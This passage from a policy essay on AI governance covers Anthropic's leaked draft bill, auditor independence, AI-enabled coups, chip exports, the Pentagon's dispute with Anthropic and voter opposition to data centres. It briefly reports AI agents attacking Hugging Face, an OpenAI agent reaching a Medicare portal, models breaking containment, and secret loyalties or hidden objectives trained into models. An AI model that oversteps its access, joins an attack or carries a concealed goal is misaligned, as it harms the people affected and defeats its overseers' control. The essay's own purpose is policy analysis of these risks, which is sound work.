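Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's defence, which thezvi reproduces. He said that the thresholds came from California law, that courts should apply a meaningful standard to such a strong power, and that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. California's SB 53 does use the same thresholds, and so does a House draft called the Great American AI Act, according to a report on ArcaMax. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft also uses them to limit when the government can stop a model.

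Cimino also said that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use, and would require a report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems. thezvi welcomed the power over internal use but claimed that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would trigger nothing in the draft. If Cimino's description is accurate, such an attack would have to be reported. But thezvi is probably right that a court couldn't stop the model, because the attack fell far short of the damage threshold.

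Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, concludes that the company put its business first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in the same post, found the bill weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act in important ways but "pretty reasonable". He noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic had recent experience of such powers. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreigners from using two of its models, and the company switched both off for everyone until the end of the month, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. After that experience, Anthropic could have wanted the court-order clause to protect itself,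 as a matter of principle, or for both reasons.

The draft is evidence of an attempt to influence policy, but it does not meet the test for capture because Congress has not passed it and so policy has not changed. The attempt has partly failed so far. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino promised clearer protection for state laws on evaluators and shutdown. Critics could object in time only because someone gave the text to a journalist.

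### Two California bills and a voluntary accord

OpenAI and Anthropic have backed two California bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would give the developer a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by the model. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

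Support from two large developers does not show that they captured the legislators behind these bills. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's argument that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group has captured no one. A company may support a good rule because it already complies, or because it wants to be more careful but would lose ground to competitors if it acted alone. It may also support a bad rule because it expects to profit. The letter of support would look the same in each case, so the bill's content is better evidence of whether capture occurred.

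AB 1405 appears to bring policy closer to the public interest, since its requirements make auditors easier to hold to account. The legal defence in SB 813 is more questionable, because it would help companies by weakening injured people's current ability to argue in court that a developer was careless. The public might still gain if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits does. If certifiers were lenient, the public would lose both protections, and companies' support for the defence would look much more like an attempt at capture.

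The September White House accord relies on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors. President Trump has encouraged industry "self-policing", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, argues in the same report that oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful. If she is right, the public needs checks that a company cannot drop when they become inconvenient.

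Still, the accord did not weaken any existing law. To show capture, a critic would have to argue that the companies got the accord adopted in place of a binding law that would otherwise have passed. They had the money to try. NDTV Profit reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI signed the accord, spent more than $445 million on the midterms. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. But Congress had not agreed on a bill, and Trump already thought regulation would hold the country back. Although the accord suited the industry, he might have offered something similar without any donations.

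### Regulators who depend on the companies

A regulator can also come to serve an industry without corruption or much lobbying, because it knows only what the industry tells it. Developers control access to unreleased models, training records and most reports of internal incidents. They employ many of the people who can interpret this evidence, and they fund a large share of AI safety research, in their own laboratories and through grants. Researchers who depend on a company for money or access may serve its interests without falsifying anything, by choosing questions that won't put their next grant at risk.

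Outside evaluators already have this problem. METR, for example, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under restrictions agreed with their developers. Thezvi objects that, under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only way to see what happens inside the company.

Anthropic's framework resembles the FAA's regime, so the failures of aircraft certification are relevant to it. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its checking. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

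Boeing gave the MAX a software system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high. The system relied on one sensor at a time. In the early design, it could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees per correction. Boeing later increased this to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about these changes, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

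Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

The FAA's oversight failed because Boeing could change a critical system without the right officials finding out, and the agency had too little independent knowledge to notice. Delegation alone does not explain the crashes, since the FAA had used it for decades while flying became extremely safe. By Carpenter and Moss's definitions, the failure was at most weak capture, because passengers were still far safer with the FAA than without it. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the agency more control over the company employees who act for it and limiting what it can delegate before reviewing a critical design itself.

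AI regulators would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which had engineers who understood flight and standards built up over many accidents. An AI developer can also change a model much faster than Boeing could change an aircraft, so an evaluator's report may describe a version no longer in use. A law that relied on outside evaluators would need to specify which changes developers must report, and make a model's approval lapse if its developer did not report them.

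### Reducing the dependence

Governments could hire more experts. An agency employing 200 specialists at an average cost of $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, less than the two AI networks spent on the midterms. Leading companies can pay their best researchers far more, so the agency would probably lose some staff to them. Its remaining staff would still know enough to question a company's claims, and the agency could make former officials wait before lobbying their old colleagues. The UK government has recruited people able to test frontier models for its AI Security Institute, although the institute still depends on developers for early access.

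Auditors are more likely to be honest if the companies they examine do not choose them. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

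An AI regulator could copy most of this design. It could charge developers a fee, then assign and rotate the evaluators itself so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to deal with evaluator shopping. Repeat checks, however, worked in Gujarat because a second person could measure the same chimney and get a comparable answer. Two teams can reasonably disagree about a model's alignment, so checkers could catch a faked test result more easily than a generous judgement. There are also few qualified evaluators, and many have worked for a frontier developer or hope to.

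Evaluators also need a legal right of access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine only the dates that OpenAI chose. A statutory right would let evaluators ask for what the developer would rather leave out. Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act here, because the draft's auditors would work continuously and have better access to information. But he warns that the access clause may conflict with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

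Disclosure is cheaper and easier to enact. Governments could publish records of officials' meetings with companies and any legislative text the companies supply, and evaluators could declare who funds them. Outsiders could then compare what a company asked for with what the final law required, which would make the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test easier to apply. Disclosure would not tell a regulator anything new about a model, so it works best alongside public experts and rights of access.

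### Ball's case for private governance

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked in the Trump White House, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and would face political pressures of its own. He proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to set standards for developers and check that developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

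Ball wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. If one adopted a poor test, the others could still use better ones, whereas a single agency might impose the same mistake on everybody. He also wants them to oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update models constantly. Such a body could routinely follow changes like those Boeing made to MCAS.

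Ball's plan shares the main weakness of regulatory markets: certifiers could attract clients by being lenient, and the government might not notice. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on government expertise, which he hopes to reduce the need for. Participation is also voluntary, so a reckless company could decline to join and risk being sued.

Another objection is that Ball's bargain would stop victims from suing the developer. If a criminal uses a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the developer may be the only party worth suing. Ball could answer that such lawsuits are slow and uncertain, and that preventing the fraud is worth more to the public. Legislators could reduce the conflict by assigning the certifier themselves and withdrawing the protection when a developer concealed relevant evidence, or they could require the developer to carry insurance that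 paid victims without a trial.

In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball has since drafted a simpler law that would require developers to assess severe risks and publish how they handle them. He expects the burden to be small because most frontier developers already write such documents. For the same reason, the law might barely change how the most careful companies behave, but it would also apply to companies that publish nothing and give outsiders written commitments to check companies against.

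## Can governments be trusted with power over advanced AI?

Dean Ball wants private bodies to oversee AI partly because he expects a central regulator to be slow and politically pressured. People have other reasons to distrust governments. Incompetent officials may halt a harmless model or leave a dangerous one running. Others may knowingly accept a danger to gain an advantage over a rival state. Leaders may also use AI against their own citizens. A government can reduce incompetence by hiring better staff, but that won't restrain a leader who wants to abuse the technology.

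### How AI could make a coup easier

Even a dictator needs many people to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later said the vote was possible partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check:

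1. Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs many others to help or stand aside, and any of them may refuse or expose the plan.
2. AI systems that outperform people could do the work of soldiers, officials and planners.
3. Whoever controlled those systems would no longer need the people they had replaced.
4. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy.

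A head of state could fill the government and army with AI systems that obeyed no one else. The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into their models, so that military robots would pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials or executives could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs ten people has a 90% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 1,000 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. Real conspirators influence one another, so the true difference is probably smaller. Copies of the same AI model are even less independent, because if a plotter finds an instruction that one copy accepts, most of the others will probably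 accept it too. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few agents refused to join, but the rest went ahead without them.

A perfectly obedient system makes this danger worse, because its user may intend a coup. A model that often misunderstood its orders would be of little help in carrying one out. If researchers solved alignment before anyone had decided whom the models should obey, they would make AI more useful to someone planning a coup.

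Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards against each route. AI systems in official use should follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, whoever gives the order. Auditors should check models for secret loyalties. Developers should share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has exclusive access, and governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

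Relying on several suppliers conflicts with the goal of preventing accidents. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams increases the risk, so a government worried about accidents might prefer a single well-guarded project. But the leaders of that project would then have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

Making a model follow the law is also hard when people dispute what the law is. A president who attempts a coup will usually claim legal authority, as South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol did in 2024, and a model may have no way to check the facts behind the claim. A model that refused too readily could also fail soldiers in a real emergency. Narrow rules, such as never helping anyone stop a legislature from meeting, would be easier to test.

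The argument assumes that AI will become much more capable than it is today and that governments will be willing to put it in charge of weapons and public offices. No army can yet replace most of its soldiers with AI. But many past coups succeeded with only a small part of the army while the rest waited to see who would win, so automating part of an army might be enough.

### Would a ban need an oppressive state?

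A government could also acquire dangerous powers while trying to prevent a catastrophe. A reader of *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argued that an authority able to stop all unauthorised AI could not stay within democratic limits. Democracies rely as little as possible on officials' goodwill, but officials with that much surveillance power could use it for anything. To maintain the ban, the state would also have to be more stable than any in history, so if the state became oppressive, people might never be able to remove it. The reader asked for an enforcement system that could block dangerous AI indefinitely but not be used to silence dissidents, and did not see how anyone could design one.

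The essay's author replied that people would keep their democracies and freedom of expression, and that governments often restrict what some industries may do. Companies could still build advanced AI if they showed it was safe.

Which of them is right depends on what inspectors have to look for. Governments can control enriched uranium without searching homes, because making it takes a large plant. But illegal drugs are easy to make and hide, and American police have used drug laws to justify wiretaps, raids on homes and the seizure of property from people who had not been convicted.

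Frontier AI currently has more in common with uranium. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would look for groups of chips worth about $500,000, which hardly any household owns. The author's reply is convincing for that kind of limit. But as training becomes more efficient, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. The reader's fear is much more reasonable for a ban on research, which would require inspectors to monitor what people write and discuss.

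### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the treaty's three official custodians. It then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme operated behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause in 1992. The programme justified all three kinds of distrust, since the state had broken its promise to gain an advantage, handled the material carelessly and lied to the people it had harmed.

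Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if each side expected the other to cheat.

The Biological Weapons Convention gave no one a right to inspect. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. This history is a strong argument against relying on a government's signature. It also supports treaties with inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

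### Chip exports and Nvidia

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's military use of AI. A worldwide limit on AI would need similar enforcement, so the American record is a useful test of whether a government will keep to a security rule that costs money.

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200.

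According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. That is equal to about 4% of the frontier AI chips Epoch AI counts worldwide. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of these chips by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, so the approvals may have added little to China's computing power.

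The administration and Nvidia have argued that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true, but the arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in sales it was supposed to restrict.

Enforcement against smuggling was also slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped get restricted chips into China. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed companies, until 23 November 2026.

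By then the case had become a scandal. Huang had acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and he resigned on 12 November. Five days later, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. President Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and they did so on the day Megaspeed went on the Entity List. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, as quoted in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

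Trump said the attorney general had assured him that officials knew of no crime by Huang and that rehiring him would not endanger the country, Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into export compliance. But official investigations were still open, and lawmakers questioned the president's role partly because he owns Nvidia shares, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*.

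Officials had an ordinary economic reason to intervene, since Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after Huang resigned. Nothing published so far shows that Trump acted for personal gain. Still, he helped choose the head of a company whose sales his administration polices, and he vouched for that person before investigators had finished. An agency enforcing an AI treaty would struggle to stay independent under a president who did the same.

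### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest recent conflict over military and surveillance uses of AI began with a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology. Days later, he designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

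The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September |
| Main reasoning | Officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic could alter the model, and the law does not require a bad motive |
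| Effect | Blocks this designation permanently | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the government's conduct contradicted its claim that Anthropic was a security threat. Hegseth had treated the company as essential to national security just before he called it a risk, and officials were still discussing work with its Mythos model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin also found that the department's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology, which the company could have corrected if officials had asked.

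The Pentagon does have a reasonable argument. Voters elect a government, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. A supplier that can change what a military model will do has some power over military operations. The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic may have had noble intentions but ruled that its actions were what mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

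A promise to use AI only lawfully gives citizens limited protection, because legislators wrote many surveillance laws when analysing data took far more labour. American agencies already buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. If reviewing one person's data took an analyst ten minutes a day, the government would need about seven million full-time analysts to cover 340 million people. If a model could do the same work for one cent per person per day, it would cost about $1.2 billion a year, and there would be no analysts to object. The Pentagon did not say it planned such a programme, but Anthropic had reason to doubt that existing law would prevent one.

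The Washington ruling also creates a problem for the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose. They want official AI systems to refuse some orders, but the judges treated Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into Claude as support for calling the company a risk. At the same time, the Pentagon's fear that a supplier could manipulate a military model is close to Davidson and colleagues' fear of secret loyalties. Congress could address both concerns by deciding itself which orders a military model must refuse, publishing the list and having inspectors check for hidden restrictions.

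### Companies as the alternative

If governments do not get power over advanced AI, companies keep it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally, warns that developers could acquire abilities that people associate with states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without democratic checks. A company might seize power deliberately, or it might gain power over a government without planning to if officials came to depend on its systems for critical operations.

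Companies can also withhold information from the people their systems affect. OpenAI delayed telling Australia that one of its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Existing reporting rules would not necessarily have helped, because California's SB 53 directs reports to a state agency and the EU's code of practice directs them to the European Commission. Neither gives Australia a right to be told about an incident on its own systems.

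Governments have concealed far worse things, as the Soviet government did at Sverdlovsk, and they can imprison people who complain. A company has no police force, and its customers can leave. But voters cannot remove its executives, and citizens generally cannot use freedom-of-information laws to get its records. A country that gave its government more control of AI would therefore trade some risks for others, and how good the trade was would depend on the limits it placed on officials.

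### Limiting everyone's power

Courts gave Anthropic partial protection. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began, but her final ruling took another five months. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone involved.

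Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it lost, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Courts can restrain a government only if officials obey them. They are a useful check on retaliation and unlawful surveillance, but they might be powerless against a leader whose AI systems carried out orders that human officials would have refused.

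Dividing authority makes abuse harder but slows the response to an emergency. Suppose two independent bodies must both approve the shutdown of a model, and each makes the wrong decision one time in ten. They would approve an unjustified shutdown only 1% of the time, but would block a justified one 19% of the time. Legislators could get much of the speed of a single authority and much of the protection of a divided one by letting one agency halt a model for a few days and requiring a judge to approve anything longer.

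A legislature can also take discretion away from an executive that has used it badly. After Huang's reinstatement, members of both parties in Congress pushed to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, so no president could approve them without a new law.

Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider the powers they grant, but legislators also need to know how officials use those powers. In 2001 the US Congress widened the government's power to demand business records and set the change to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it several times, while the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the program in 2013. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful. The provision expired at the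 start of June, and a day later Congress passed a law that restored it but banned bulk collection.

If an AI ban had an expiry date, developers could resume dangerous work if legislators failed to agree on a renewal. Congress could instead keep the ban in place and let only the most intrusive enforcement powers expire, such as the right to read researchers' messages.

Developers can publish the rules they want their models to follow, including whom the models should obey. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Outsiders can criticise such a document and notice when a company changes it. But the constitution covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it. Citizens would most need to see the rules for models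 that the military or police use, and a government is most likely to keep those rules secret.

A published rule also doesn't show what a model has learned. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested how well four teams could find a hidden aim that the researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and they found the aim. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed. This was one exercise with a planted aim, and a capable state might hide a loyalty more carefully. But it suggests that inspectors need much more than a chance to talk to the model.

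Most current laws would not give inspectors that access to a government's own systems. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislatures already have committees that examine secret intelligence programmes, and could give similar committees technical staff and access to military models. Opposition members would need the power to start an inspection themselves, since a leader planning to misuse a model would probably control the majority.

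## What can public movements change?

Legislators are more likely to demand access to a government's AI systems if their voters care about the subject. Public movements try to make voters care, and to make politicians and companies respond. In November 2026 American voters approved about 40 local limits on data centres, though many probably cared more about water and electricity bills than about AI escaping human control.

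### What the campaigns want

In March 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and technology executives, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. A smaller group, Stop AI, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

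The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met, rather than for a fixed period. There must be broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bengio signed the statement, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

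In July 2026 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of frontier AI development. Politicians may take employees more seriously than other campaigners, because employees know the technology and many would lose money if their companies slowed down.

Opponents of local data centres have more modest demands. They usually want a town to refuse a project, limit its electricity use or let residents vote on it. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of this opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from an xAI facility and the lack of public oversight.

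### From protest to policy

A movement can put a subject on the political agenda and make insiders' warnings harder to ignore. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that within about a week, members of Congress had begun several new bipartisan efforts on AI. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their bill to test AI systems. Their letter cited recent hacking by AI agents, so the employees' warnings were not the only cause. The House left for a six-week recess without acting.

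Public anger can also change what politicians think they can support. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the advocacy group Public Citizen later found the state still issuing some.

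He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Michigan voters elected Abdul El-Sayed to the Senate and William Lawrence to the House. El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence, and Lawrence campaigned mainly against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

It is hard to say how many votes the issue won for any of them, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and Trump was very unpopular. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers for The Conversation, found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. Some may have chosen a candidate because of data centres, while others may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked.

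The new Congress has not yet met, but its members have begun to respond. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, Lau and colleagues report. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, according to Crowell & Moring. The outgoing Senate has already acted on electricity, voting 73 to 25 six days after the election to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from the power costs of data centres.

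### What worried the 56%

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Politicians and journalists have cited the 56% total as a mandate to regulate AI, but that conclusion is too specific to draw from the question.

The pollsters treated "AI & data centers" as one item, so someone angry about a noisy data centre and someone afraid of human extinction could give the same answer. Voters could also call any number of subjects important. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) lists five, and AI and data centres came last, far behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%.

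A month earlier, Pew Research Center had asked registered voters about AI by itself. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, with 44% calling it very important to their vote (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

Two surveys asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed a data centre in their area. One appears in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, with further figures in The Washington Times (2026), and the other appears in The Conversation.

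| Reason | Gallup, April 2026 | The Conversation, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of resources (Gallup) or environmental harm (The Conversation) | 50% | 28% |
| Quality of life | 22% | 15% |
| Living costs (Gallup) or utility bills (The Conversation) | 20% | 10% |
| Negative views of AI (Gallup) or distrust of AI and the industry (The Conversation) | 14% | 13% |

Only about one person in seven mentioned AI itself, and some of them may have meant job losses or the power of technology companies. More people mentioned the environment than electricity bills.

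The trend over 2026 also suggests that local concerns mattered most. Opposition to nearby data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If growing fear of AI had caused the change, both figures would probably have risen.

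Still, opposition to data centres is connected to attitudes toward AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres in their community. Some may dislike AI in general but raise concerns about water because a town council can act on them.

People worry about dangerous AI when pollsters ask them about it directly. About eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% a high risk of many jobs disappearing,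 and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Campaigners can therefore find wide support for safety rules, but they can't assume that everyone who voted against a data centre did so to support such rules.

### Does the public want to slow the frontier?

Koonin claimed in June that public resistance to AI is overwhelmingly about how people deploy and use it, not whether the United States stays at the frontier. The reasons people gave for opposing data centres largely support him, as does CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the country must develop it faster than China.

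But Koonin counts AI's energy needs as a matter of use. Companies also need data centres to train frontier models, so a town that refuses one also restricts development, whether or not its residents meant to. He also wrote before the attack on Hugging Face and the employees' warnings. By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, which is an opinion about development. Most people seem to want frontier development to slow down while their own country stays ahead. Those wishes conflict unless China slows down too, and few voters have had to choose between them.

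### What the ballot measures can stop

Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. Other trackers count as many as 46 measures.

Many of the measures only delay data centre projects, for example by 180 days, or limit their size, although some reports described the results as a wave of bans. The most common type was a cap on power demand, typically 25 megawatts. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, by votes of 76% and 77%, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

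Such a cap would not stop a company from training a frontier model. At roughly one kilowatt per H100 chip, a 25-megawatt site could run 25,000 of them. At half their top speed, they would take about three months to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts.

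Tom's Hardware also reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The new measures may have more effect on later projects, but companies can move those to other states. National Law Review predicts that sites that already have approval will become more valuable, because new competitors will find it harder to build. A local limit could therefore help the companies that built first, whether or not their models are safe.

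A federal moratorium would stop companies from simply moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026, months before the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the bill as a pause in AI development. It would halt AI data centres until national safeguards ensured that:

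- AI is safe and effective
- workers share in the economic gains
- AI does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, so that American companies could not move their data centres there. Congress has not passed it.

Combining these demands brings together people who fear for their jobs, their water and their lives, but the coalition could split. Trump has already persuaded technology companies to promise to pay for the power they use. If they kept that promise and built quieter data centres that used less water, many residents might drop their opposition even though the AI models would be just as dangerous. Congress would also need a way to decide when AI is "safe and effective", which no regulator has.

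### The nuclear freeze

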